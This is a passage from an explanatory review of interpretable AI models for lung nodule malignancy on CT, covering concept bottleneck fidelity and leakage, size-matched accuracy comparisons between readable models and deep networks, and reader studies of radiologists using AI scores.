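Tushar and colleagues tested how well a strict bottleneck works on data from outside LIDC-IDRI with known outcomes. They started from two foundation models, networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of scans for reuse in many tasks, and left both unchanged. CT-FM was trained on whole CT scans and represents a nodule and its surroundings with 512 numbers. FMCIB was trained specifically on nodules and other lesions, takes a tighter 50 mm cube as input and produces 4,096 numbers.

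They then added two simple layers:

1. For each of the eight LIDC-IDRI attributes, a ridge regression (a weighted sum that penalizes large weights) estimates the radiologists' median rating from the foundation model's numbers. It learned from 2,610 LIDC-IDRI nodules.
2. An additive model computes the risk of malignancy from the eight estimates and the nodule's size. It learned from 5,302 nodules in the National Lung Screening Trial.

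The researchers measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in radiologists' ratings that the estimates account for. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than giving every nodule the average rating. They also raised each attribute from its 10th percentile to its 90th, keeping everything else the same, and recorded the average change in risk.

| Attribute | R², CT-FM | R², FMCIB | Risk change, CT-FM | Risk change, FMCIB |
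|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 0.11 | 0.24 | +2 points | +5 points |
| Spiculation | 0.08 | 0.17 | +3 points | +3 points |
| Texture | 0.07 | 0.17 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lobulation | 0.05 | 0.15 | +4 points | +7 points |
| Sphericity, calcification | Near 0 | Near 0 | Minimal | Minimal |

R² was also near zero for internal structure, and editing the margin barely changed the risk. The highest R², 0.24, leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Disagreement among radiologists accounts for some of this, but probably not for values near zero. The R² values come from cross-validation, which tests each regression on nodules that were not used to fit it. On its training nodules, FMCIB had an R² of 0.98, because a regression with 4,096 inputs can fit 2,610 ratings almost exactly.

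The predictions of malignancy were no better than those from size alone:

| Inputs | AUC, held-out trial nodules | AUC, Duke nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM attributes and size | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| FMCIB attributes and size | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT-FM's 512 numbers, without size | Lower | 0.60 |
| FMCIB's 4,096 numbers, without size | Lower | 0.67 |

The bottleneck models outperformed models that used the raw numbers from the same networks, but only the bottleneck models also had nodule size as an input, so the result does not show that attributes transfer better to new hospitals. Tushar and colleagues plan to test the raw numbers together with size, which would be a fairer comparison. Their AUCs are also not comparable with the 0.89 that Zhuang's group reported on Duke scans, because Zhuang's group ranked patients by cancer within a year, while Tushar's group ranked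 individual nodules.

The edits raise further doubts about what the estimated attributes mean. In both models, editing lobulation changed the predicted risk more than editing spiculation did, whereas spiculation is by far the stronger warning sign according to the clinical evidence in *Navigating pulmonary nodules*. The estimated "lobulation" may partly reflect something else that accompanies cancer.

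The edits also cover a narrower range than a radiologist would use. When a regression predicts poorly, its estimates cluster around the average. With an R² of 0.17, the estimates typically spread only about 0.41 times (√0.17) as widely as the ratings. The 90th percentile of estimated spiculation may therefore correspond to modest spicules. A radiologist who enters a 5 would give the additive model a value far above those it was trained on, and the experiment does not show how sensible the resulting risk estimate would be.

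This still supports transparency. Because the model is additive, readers can see that nodule size accounts for most of the predicted risk and the attributes for little, which might not have been visible in a black-box model with the same AUC.

### Low fidelity and leakage

An attribute model can compute its score exactly as shown and still give a misleading reason. One cause is inaccurate attribute estimates. If the network estimates spiculation poorly, "high risk because of spiculation" can correctly identify the number that raised the score even when the nodule has no spicules. A radiologist can catch some of these errors by looking at the scan. But with an R² of 0.17 there would be many, and a doctor who has to rate every attribute again gains little from the software's estimates.

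The other cause, leakage, is harder to see. An attribute score leaks when it carries information about the diagnosis that the attribute does not contain. Suppose emphysema raises the risk of cancer, but the model in the earlier example has no input for it. During joint training, the network can reduce its diagnostic errors by adding a point to the spiculation score whenever it detects emphysema around the nodule. A 12 mm nodule with a true spiculation of 2 and a lobulation of 2 then gets a spiculation of 3 and a risk of 17%. The radiologist correctly changes the 3 to a 2, and the risk falls to 10%. But the patient still has emphysema, so the correction has removed a valid warning.

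Measures of attribute accuracy can miss leakage, since the inflated score of 3 would count as correct under the within-one-point standard. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is also difficult to detect from a model's performance because it does not make the predictions worse.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish between leakage of the diagnosis into an attribute, as in this example, and leakage between attributes, such as a spiculation score that also reflects lobulation. They trained models jointly on an artificial task with two yes-or-no attributes, using different values of λ. When λ was only 0.01, the scores for one attribute followed the final answer more closely than they followed the attribute itself. The causes of leakage they identify include too little weight on the attribute ratings, an incomplete list of attributes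 and a final classifier of the wrong form. Their leakage measures also predicted well how differently models respond when someone corrects their attributes.

The experiment with 20 annotated images contains a striking case from lung nodules. Gallée and colleagues also trained a plain concept bottleneck model jointly on the same data:

| Images with attribute ratings | Average attribute accuracy | Malignancy accuracy |
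|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| 19,713 | 94.2% | 91.6% |

With 20 annotated images, the network's scores for the eight attributes were almost always wrong, even when a score within one point counted as correct, but its diagnoses were as accurate as with full annotation. The network had evidently used the eight scores to encode malignancy instead of the attributes. A doctor who saw only the diagnostic accuracy could not have known that the attribute scores offered as reasons were wrong.

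Researchers have proposed several tests for leakage:

- Compare how well the diagnosis follows from the estimated attributes and from the true ones. If the estimates do better, they must contain something extra. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns this gap into a score.
- Shuffle the attribute ratings among the training images and train the model again. The ratings then say nothing about the image or the diagnosis, so any accuracy that remains must come from elsewhere. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test.
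- Try to reproduce the model's predictions from the displayed scores alone. A shortfall means that the model has another route to its answer.

ConRad allows a rough comparison with true attributes. When Brocki and Chung replaced the estimated attributes with the radiologists' ratings and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to as much as 0.927. Strong leakage would have made accuracy fall, and the rise is consistent with how they trained the model, because the network that estimates the attributes never learned from the malignancy labels. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same radiologists rated both the attributes and malignancy, which gives their attribute ratings an advantage over the estimates.

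*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models that identify bird species in photographs, including concept embedding models, which pass a vector for each attribute to the final classifier instead of a single score. In one setting, a simple classifier that used these vectors was 5 percentage points more accurate than one that used the displayed scores. In a harder setting, the difference was 16 points. Proto-Caps and HierViT also use vectors to make the diagnosis, so their displayed scores could likewise leave out information that affects it.

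The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two steps independently and reduce each attribute to yes or no before using it for the diagnosis. Such a model cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition, but it may also be less accurate, because a yes-or-no answer discards the difference between slight and marked spiculation. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining some models to their attributes can substantially reduce their accuracy. For lung nodules, a better compromise may be to give the model the missing information as separate, readable inputs, as the Brock model does with size, emphysema and location in an upper lobe. If emphysema has its own input, a network gains less accuracy by encoding it in the spiculation score.

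### Testing for the right reasons with artificial nodules

Nobody knows the exact rule that connects a nodule's appearance on a real scan to its diagnosis, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the right one. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simple gray drawn shapes whose diagnosis follows from a known rule. A program sets each shape's roundness, spiculation, edge sharpness, size, brightness and the presence of an internal structure, and calculates the "diagnosis" on a scale from 1 to 5.

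The main test changes one attribute and keeps the rest of the image the same. When spiculation goes from its lowest to its highest value, the rule raises the average diagnosis by 1.4 points. HierViT's predictions rose by 1.63 points, so the model had learned the direction and roughly the strength of the effect.

The models did worse on a rule that combines two attributes. An oval outline adds 2 points and a round one subtracts 2, but an internal structure reverses the effect. The models followed this rule only for shapes without an internal structure. Attributes also interact in real nodules, where high density can mean different things depending on whether the nodule is solid or part-solid.

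FunnyNodules also provides the exact region that matters for each attribute, such as the spikes for spiculation. In the original HierViT study, an expert on lung nodules reviewed example heat maps and confirmed that the network focused on the edge for spiculation and on the interior for sphericity. On the artificial nodules, the heat maps followed the general outline and matched the attribute's region poorly. The two results concern different images, but they are a reason not to rely on a few convincing examples.

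To compare the accuracy of the diagnosis with that of the attributes, Gallée and colleagues propose a Trust Index:

TI = P − A / P

Here P is the accuracy of the diagnosis and A is the average accuracy of the attributes. A clearly positive value is a warning that the model diagnoses well but predicts the attributes poorly. The plain bottleneck model trained on 20 annotated images would have an index of 0.914 − 0.191 / 0.914, or about 0.7. A negative value suggests that the model recognizes the attributes but has not learned how they determine the diagnosis. On FunnyNodules, the plain bottleneck model's index improved from −1.34 with 100 training images to −0.08 with 1,800.

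The index can mislead because it is 0, the ideal score, whenever A equals P². A model with 90% accuracy for the diagnosis and 81% for the attributes would therefore score perfectly, although it gets the attributes wrong more often than the diagnosis. The index also cannot detect leakage when the attribute scores are accurate. Changing one attribute at a time is more informative because it shows which attributes affect the prediction.

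The researchers did not tune the networks for this dataset, and they warn that results on abstract shapes do not carry over directly to patients. Passing shows that a network's design can learn this kind of rule, but the same design trained on hospital scans could still learn to rely on ECG electrodes, which FunnyNodules does not contain. Checking for that would require real scans in which only the spicules or the margin change. The editing method from the Sybil audit removes and inserts whole nodules, so it would need much finer control to produce such scans.

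## Whether readable models are less accurate

A readable model lets a doctor check how it reached its prediction, but that wouldn't justify missing cancers that a black-box model would catch. Researchers disagree about whether readable models miss such cancers. Most published comparisons can't resolve the disagreement, because they score models against radiologists' opinions or use test sets in which nodule size largely separates malignant from benign nodules.

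### The case for a loss and Rudin's reply

Any list of named features leaves out some of the information in the scan. Suppose two nodules have the same diameter, density and spiculation, but only one is cancer. A model limited to those three inputs must give both the same risk, while a network that takes the voxels as input may find a difference. Noa Antonissen, who led a test of such a network, says in RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) that AI takes account of factors "we might not even see on the CT scan."

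In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple models such as logistic regression often predict about as well as neural networks when the data are a table of meaningful measurements. In one of her examples, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors.

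Rudin also thinks that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of readability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

Her claim is more modest for images. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and argues that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Data on a lung nodule start as an image and become a table only when a radiologist or a program measures the nodule. Accuracy can therefore be lost both when the scan is reduced to named features and when a simple formula combines them.

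At the second step, results from large datasets support Rudin. Researchers who pooled 16,797 nodules from four screening studies trained three types of model on the same 642 radiomic features and nine facts about each patient. In cross-validation, the lasso, which produces a weighted sum, had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.933 for boosted trees and 0.916 for a random forest. But the final weighted sum had 142 inputs. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, so a doctor could recalculate such a score without being able to say why it was high.

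Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that whoever deploys a black box should have to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. For lung nodules, whether a black box is justified then depends on the test used to decide if two models are equally accurate.

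### Circular labels in LIDC-IDRI

On LIDC-IDRI, readable models seem to be no less accurate. ConRad, for instance, came within half a percentage point of an end-to-end network. But the labels in such tests are usually malignancy ratings from the same radiologists who rated the nodules' attributes. A radiologist who considers spicules a sign of cancer will tend to rate a spiculated nodule high for both spiculation and malignancy.

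Radiologists' ratings of a nodule's attributes predict their ratings of its malignancy well. When researchers gave classifiers only the attribute ratings, without any image, the best AUC for predicting the malignancy ratings was 0.93. Adding diameter and volume raised it to 0.95. Accuracy without the size measures was 86%, and the researchers calculated that even an ideal classifier could reach only 90% from those ratings. The four most useful attributes were spiculation, lobulation, subtlety and calcification. A model with these inputs learns how radiologists judge malignancy, and their judgment may not reflect how cancer behaves.

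A more accurate model can even score lower on such labels. Suppose radiologists rate 50 of 100 nodules as malignant and 50 as benign, and that 35 of the first group and 10 of the second are cancers. A model that copies the ratings would score 100% on these labels, although it would be right about only 75 nodules. A model that classified every nodule correctly would score 75%.

Researchers can't simply switch to the true diagnoses, because LIDC-IDRI has few of them. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) reports tissue confirmation for only 77 malignant and 36 benign cases. With so few cases, a difference of a few percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

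Many experiments also remove the hardest nodules. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* (2018) treats nodules rated 1 or 2 as benign and those rated 4 or 5 as malignant, and excludes those rated 3, "indeterminate." In the sample used by *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*, indeterminate nodules made up 323 of 1,109 (29%). *Quantitative imaging features improve discrimination of malignancy in pulmonary nodules* notes that a trained radiologist can often easily diagnose the nodules of highest and lowest risk. If almost any reasonable model can classify the remaining nodules, similar scores reveal little about how models compare on the ones for which a doctor would want help.

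Rated attributes can be tested without this circularity if the outcome is a diagnosis. *Radiological Image Traits Predictive of Cancer Status in Pulmonary Nodules* scored 24 traits in 172 patients and fitted a linear classifier to actual cancer status, both with and without measures of size. The vision-language study by Zhuang's group also used diagnoses, and a logistic regression on radiologists' descriptors did as well as the network. That result is better evidence for readable models than any result on LIDC-IDRI ratings, but the test patients were not matched for nodule size.

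### Why nodule size hides differences

In most collections, the malignant nodules are much larger than the benign ones, so size alone ranks most pairs of a malignant and a benign nodule correctly. This raises the AUC of any model that uses size. Suppose 90% of the pairs are easy in this way, and two models each rank 98% of them correctly. Among the other 10%, where the nodules are about the same size, model A ranks 60% correctly and model B 79%.

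| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on all pairs | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| AUC on pairs of similar size | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

A doctor already knows the nodule's size and wants to know what else the scan shows. That information is in the second row, but evaluation on an ordinary test set produces only the first row.

Reeves, Xie and Jirapatnakul (2015), in *Automated pulmonary nodule CT image characterization in lung cancer screening*, measured the effect on 736 solid or mostly solid nodules with known outcomes. They computed 46 features of shape, density, surface curvature and margin. They picked 163 malignant and 163 benign nodules of 5 to 14 mm, with nearly the same size distribution in both groups. The table compares size alone with logistic regression and with the better of two support vector machines, which can fit curved boundaries between malignant and benign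 nodules.

| Test nodules | Training nodules | Size alone | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 736 | All | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 326 size-balanced | All | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 326 size-balanced | Size-balanced | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The 46 features improved only slightly on size in the full set, but they were clearly informative in the balanced set. Retraining on balanced nodules helped because the original models had learned to rely on size. Training separate models for small and large nodules raised the AUC further, to 0.74, although this gain could be due to chance.

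The same table gives some reason for caution about Rudin's argument. The AUC of logistic regression was only 0.01 lower than that of the support vector machine on all nodules, but 0.08 lower on the size-balanced ones. The simpler model may therefore lose accuracy when size doesn't help with the diagnosis. The evidence is weak, since the AUC of logistic regression varied widely between the five rounds of cross-validation (a standard deviation of 0.095). Larger training sets might also narrow the gap.

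### Networks against PanCan and radiologists

The strongest evidence that black-box models are more accurate comes from two tests on size-matched nodules with known outcomes. Antonissen's group trained a network on 16,077 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, of which 1,249 were malignant. They then tested the network and PanCan, the readable model with nine inputs, on first scans from Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. The AUCs come from RSNA and from Antonissen's paper, *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*.

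| Test nodules | Malignant | Benign | Network | PanCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 7,614 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm | 129 | 2,086 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Matched for size | 180 | 360 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Judged by the first row alone, the readable model loses almost no accuracy. With size taken away, however, PanCan was not far above chance.

One published case shows how this happens. A 74-year-old man had a 9.7 mm nodule that turned out to be squamous cell carcinoma. Few of PanCan's risk factors applied, since the nodule was not spiculated or in an upper lobe and the man had no emphysema or family history of lung cancer. PanCan estimated a 3.2% risk of cancer, while the network estimated 32.3%. PanCan also overestimated the risk of a benign 19 mm nodule at 32.7%, compared with the network's 4.7%. The researchers chose these cases because the network did better on them, so they don't show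 how common such differences are.

With thresholds low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, the network classified 68% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47% for PanCan. Fewer people would need an early repeat scan or a biopsy if the network were used.

*Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, by Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, describes the LUNA25 challenge, which compared software with radiologists. Teams could train their software on a public set of 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules. The external test set had 156 malignant nodules and 312 benign ones of matching size, all between 5 and 15 mm. Radiologists read 300 of the test nodules, 100 malignant and 200 benign.

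The best system had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84), while the 65 radiologists in the published analysis averaged 0.70. At the same specificity as the radiologists, the system correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules, and at the same sensitivity it raised 20% fewer false alarms. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026) reports that the system outscored 62 of the 65 individually. In *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, the organizers had predicted only that AI would be no worse than the average radiologist. An earlier network, in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021), had performed comparably to thoracic radiologists.

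LUNA25's *Reader Study* reports that these radiologists received only one scan, the patient's age and gender, and the nodule's volume and diameter. In a clinic, they might also have earlier scans and a smoking history. The comparison also included no readable model, so it shows that networks can beat people who look for visible signs, but not that they can beat a formula that uses those signs.

### Radiomics and deep learning on the same nodules

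A comparison of features and networks is fairer when both use the same patients. Astaraki, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Comparative Study of Radiomics and Deep-Learning Based Methods*, using 1,297 nodules from the 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl, a public competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. A radiologist outlined the nodules, and PyRadiomics computed 1,334 features. In five-fold cross-validation, the best radiomics model had an AUC of 0.79 and the best end-to-end network had 0.80. This difference is smaller than the usual variation between folds.

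After further tuning, radiomics appeared to do much better, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.82, but this result is doubtful. Only 421 of the nodules were malignant, so Astaraki and colleagues created 455 artificial ones by blending the features of real malignant nodules. They seem to have done so before dividing the data for cross-validation. An artificial nodule in the test fold could then be a blend of two nodules in the training folds, which would make it too easy to classify. Adding the artificial nodules, with no other change, raised one classifier's AUC from 0.78 to 0.89.

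The untuned result is therefore the one to rely on. It suggests that with about 1,300 nodules, fixed formulas capture as much as a network can learn. It doesn't establish that a readable model would do as well, because 1,334 features combined by a complex classifier are hardly more readable than a network. The competition also supplied diagnoses by patient, not by nodule, so some benign nodules in patients with cancer may have been counted as malignant. The test also didn't use external data or match nodules for size.

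Bodard and colleagues compared finished systems on 2,065 patients from the National Lung Screening Trial. Most of the researchers work for Median Technologies, which makes the system that ranked first.

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brock (PanCan) | Weighted sum of rated inputs | 0.939 |
| Sybil | Deep network | 0.94 |
| Median's system | Small networks and feature-based models combined | 0.980 |

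The readable model was as accurate as Sybil. Bodard and colleagues warn that Brock's score may be too high because some test patients may also have been used to fit it. Size helped here too, since nodule volume alone had an AUC of 0.88 on scans from the same trial. The most accurate system combined radiomic features with its networks, so high accuracy did not require giving up measured features. But a doctor could not follow how so many models produced one score.

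### How much of the gap comes from readability

PanCan scored 0.60 and the network 0.79, but besides readability, the two models differ in their training data and inputs. The network learned from 1,249 malignant nodules and PanCan from only about 100, because its developers used the rest of their 144 for testing. The network also takes the scan itself as input, while PanCan uses a few ratings and measurements that researchers had chosen by 2013. For example, PanCan records spiculation only as present or absent and has no input for lobulation, margin sharpness or calcification. A readable model could use all of these features and learn from the same nodules as the network.

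The radiologists' results in LUNA25 give a rough idea of how much such inputs might add. Their average of 0.70 is about halfway between PanCan's score and the network's, on size-matched nodules from the same three European trials. The two test sets are not identical, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that radiologists can see much of what PanCan misses. A formula fitted to radiologists' ratings might even outperform them, because it could weigh the signs more consistently.

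Adding inputs makes a weighted sum more accurate on ordinary test sets. In the pooled data from four screening studies, the lasso had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out nodules, and the Brock model had an AUC of 0.87. But the malignant and benign nodules were not matched for size, and in two of the studies the researchers relied partly on a radiologist's suspicion to decide which nodule in a cancer patient was malignant. The lasso also used 142 inputs, many of them features that no clinician could picture.

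Networks can use tissue around the nodule, such as emphysema or a distorted vessel, but so can radiomic models. Health Imaging's *Radiomic features classify lung cancer from benign nodules* describes a study of 290 patients in which researchers computed features inside and around the nodule. Some of what a network uses around the nodule may also be undesirable, like the ECG electrodes in the Sybil audit. An external test removes part of the false advantage this gives the network, because an artifact of one trial may be missing or mean something else in another.

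Models can also use a patient's earlier scans, and results from different clinics suggest that this can matter more than the choice between a readable model and a network. Researchers ran eight published models on the same groups of patients. The table shows results for three of them: the Brock model, Sybil, and TDViT, which is a network that uses successive scans.

| Patients | Number | Brock | Sybil | TDViT |
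|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening trial, with nodules | 896 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Incidental nodules, Nashville | 364 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Incidental nodules, Pittsburgh | 117 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Incidental nodules, Denver | 115 | 0.71 | 0.76 | – |
| Incidental nodules, 12 centers, matched for size | 131 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Nodules sent for biopsy | 373 | 0.50 | 0.62 | – |

Among patients whose nodules were found by screening or incidentally, Sybil outperformed Brock most clearly in the National Lung Screening Trial, which also supplied Sybil's training scans. In the size-matched group, Brock, the readable model, scored slightly higher than Sybil, and the network that used earlier scans scored well above both. That group is small, so the order of Brock and Sybil could easily reverse. Among nodules suspicious enough for doctors to biopsy, Brock did no better than chance and Sybil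 did only modestly better.

Ye and colleagues caution that the Brock model does not transfer directly to incidental nodules or to referral clinics where cancer is common. They also describe models with readable inputs that Brock lacks. The Herder model adds PET uptake to a clinical estimate, and TREAT 2.0, built on 1,401 patients referred to specialists, includes growth, symptoms and lung function. Growth is especially promising. Among nodules that radiologists had matched across two scans, Bodard and colleagues found that growth rate alone had an AUC of 0.92. The AUC fell to 0.81 when they followed only each patient's largest nodule, as the Dutch-Belgian protocol does.

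Requiring readable features probably reduces accuracy somewhat for nodules of similar size, but 0.19 is too high an estimate of the loss. Part of that figure comes from PanCan's short list of inputs and smaller training set, which developers could change without making the model unreadable. The remaining loss could still be important. The attribute models of Tushar and colleagues did no better than size alone, but their software estimated the attributes poorly. The difficulty may therefore lie in measuring readable features automatically, even if those features contain most of the needed information.

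### The missing comparison

No published test described here compares a strong readable model with a strong network under equal conditions. Such a test would train both on the same nodules with the same confirmed outcomes, then compare them on size-matched nodules from other institutions. The readable model should have the inputs that radiologists use, including margin, the size of any solid portion, emphysema, and growth where earlier scans exist. The network should receive the same scans and facts about the patient.

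The test should also run the readable model twice, once with attributes rated by radiologists and once with attributes estimated by software. If only the first version matched the network's accuracy, developers would know to improve how the software measures the attributes. If both versions were less accurate than the network, the list of attributes would be incomplete. The test should include nodules that radiologists find indeterminate, and it should check calibration as well as AUC.

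The main practical obstacle would be the size of the test set. With 100 malignant and 200 benign nodules, the confidence interval around the winning LUNA25 system's score extended about 0.05 on each side. Comparing two models on the same nodules narrows the uncertainty about their difference, but a real loss of 0.02 or 0.03 could still go unnoticed. Training data are less of a problem, since the LUNA25 nodules are public. A developer could fit a readable model to them now, and Rudin's weaker rule would require anyone selling a proprietary nodule score to publish the readable model's accuracy alongside that of their own.

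## What explanations do for radiologists assessing lung nodules

In most reader studies, doctors assess the same nodules with and without software. Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing the software's score alone with the score plus reasons. Only two small studies of lung nodules on CT appear to have done this. The larger studies measure how much doctors gain from advice without reasons.

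### Scores without reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT* (Kim, Oke and colleagues, 2022), six radiologists and six lung physicians used the Optellum software on 300 nodules of 5 to 30 mm, half of them malignant. After scrolling through a scan, the reader estimated the risk of cancer on a 100-point scale and chose a next step, from no action to surgery. The software then displayed a score from 1 to 10, and the reader gave a second estimate and recommendation. A chart showed how often nodules with each score are malignant. The screen did not show which features had influenced the score or how uncertain it was.

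The average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and all twelve readers improved. Kim and colleagues also checked two thresholds from American guidelines, which recommend repeat scans when a nodule's risk is below 5% and allow a surgical biopsy when it is above 65%.

| Risk threshold | Sensitivity, without and with the score | Specificity, without and with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.1%, 97.9% | 37.4%, 42.3% |
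| 65% | 52.6%, 63.1% | 87.3%, 89.9% |

The twelve readers made 1,800 assessments of malignant nodules. They put a cancer in the lowest-risk group 107 times without the score and 38 times with it. The score also increased agreement among the readers, more on the risk category (kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.58) than on what to do next (0.44 to 0.52).

Part of the gain may come from the procedure, because readers gave their second answer right after the first and no comparison group took a second look without the score. Readers also had no information about the patients, such as age or smoking history, which may have made the software more useful than it would be in a clinic. Optellum funded the study, but researchers with no ties to the company analyzed the data.

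*AI-Assistance Improving Lung Nodule Risk Assessment in Lung Cancer Screening* (Voyton, Siot and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain in the RELIVE study, in which 16 American radiologists read scans with and without Median Technologies' eyonis LCS. The scans came from 480 screening patients, 160 of whom had cancer. Each radiologist read scans from 120 patients twice, at least 28 days apart. The average AUC was 0.828 without the software and 0.843 with it, and radiologists with two to six years of experience gained the most. Median Technologies funded the study.

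The FDA summary of RELIVE, in Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)* (2026), gives a confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.029 for the gain in AUC. It also describes the report the radiologists received, which gives each nodule's slice number, diameters and volume, two pictures, and a score from 1 to 10 with the malignancy rate for that score in a reference population. A radiologist could check the measurements against the scan, but the report does not mention the nodule's margin or show how its size affected the score.

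Voyton and colleagues report that specificity in RELIVE rose from 64.8% to 70.0% with the software, while the FDA summary reports a rise from 49.5% to 53.6%. The summary's figures are based on the radiologists' follow-up decisions, so the two sets probably differ because they use different thresholds. By the FDA figures, the software would spare about four in every 100 cancer-free patients an unnecessary change from their normal yearly screening. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 92.5% without the software and 93.8% with it.

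The software gave readers in the third study even less information, only an on-screen card with the word "benign" or "malignant." *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which twelve Chinese radiologists with one to five years of experience assessed 463 nodules from 400 patients, once with DeepFAN and once without, four weeks apart. All the patients had had surgery, so pathologists could confirm every diagnosis, but the nodules were probably more suspicious than those in everyday practice.

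The radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.667 to 0.776. DeepFAN alone had an AUC of 0.954 on the same nodules. The error rates show how much of its advice the radiologists left unused:

| | Malignant nodules called benign | Benign nodules called malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 31% | 40% |
| Radiologists with DeepFAN | 23% | 27% |
| DeepFAN alone | 5% | 15% |

A radiologist who copied DeepFAN's answer from every card would have made far fewer mistakes than the group did. But the researchers had not told the group how accurate DeepFAN was, so the radiologists had little reason to defer to it.

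With DeepFAN, the radiologists corrected 43% of their false alarms and 41% of their missed cancers. These corrections alone would have cut false alarms from 40% to about 23% of benign nodules, and missed cancers from 31% to about 18% of malignant ones. The final rates were 27% and 23%, so the radiologists must also have made new errors on about one nodule in 20. DeepFAN did not necessarily cause these errors, because radiologists do not always make the same judgment again after four weeks. The same inconsistency probably accounts for some of the corrections.

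Zhu and colleagues report that radiologists failed to match DeepFAN because they often rejected correct advice on nodules with misleading signs, such as benign nodules that look malignant. They also report that the radiologists' experience, personality and attitude toward AI did not explain the failure.

An explanation might have changed their minds, and DeepFAN already produces some of the information needed for one. It estimates lobulation, spiculation and density while making its prediction, and its web version displays such characteristics to users. However, these may be the wrong reasons to show for the nodules in question. If a benign nodule has spicules and DeepFAN correctly classifies it as benign, displaying the word "spiculated" would support the radiologist's mistaken judgment that it is malignant. The radiologist would need to know what outweighed the spicules.

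Readers in earlier studies also saw little more than a number. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review from 2023, includes one study in which readers saw the probabilities of benign and malignant disease as percentages and another in which they saw a number between 0 and 1.

### Adding the nodule's features

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, compared showing a score with and without a list of features. Their 20 participants came from seven Dutch hospitals and included three residents and a nuclear radiologist. Each participant assessed seven heart CT scans that had shown nodules by chance. Before seeing the software's output, they recorded the nodules they found, the patient's risk of cancer and the follow-up they would advise. They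 could then change their answers after seeing the output.

All participants saw a mark on each nodule the software had detected, its classification as benign or malignant, and the software's confidence in that classification. Half of them also saw the nodule's longest diameter, solidity, margin and location. The researchers expected this group to understand the software better, trust it more and follow its advice more often.

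The study measured trust with a questionnaire of 12 statements, such as "This model is trustworthy," which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants filled it in before a tutorial on the software, after the tutorial and after the seven scans. Over the seven scans, trust fell in the group that saw the features (P = .02) and did not change significantly in the other group. The two groups' changes also differed significantly (P = .03).

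The features had no detectable effect on how often participants changed their answers. The table combines both groups. In total, 20 participants each assessed seven scans, giving 140 assessments.

| Part of the assessment | Changed after seeing the output | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 of 140 | More nodules (23) |
| Risk of malignancy | 32 of 140 | Higher risk (24) |
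| Follow-up advice | 12 of 140 | Earlier follow-up (8) |

The study could have detected only a large difference. Ewals and colleagues calculated that they needed 124 assessments to distinguish a 30% rate of change from a 10% rate, assuming that assessments by the same participant are only slightly more alike than assessments by different participants. For the malignancy estimates, however, differences between participants accounted for about 20% of the variation in who made changes. With seven assessments per person, 140 assessments therefore carry about as much information as 140 / (1 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 64 independent ones. The features may have made participants somewhat more or less likely to follow the advice without the study detecting it.

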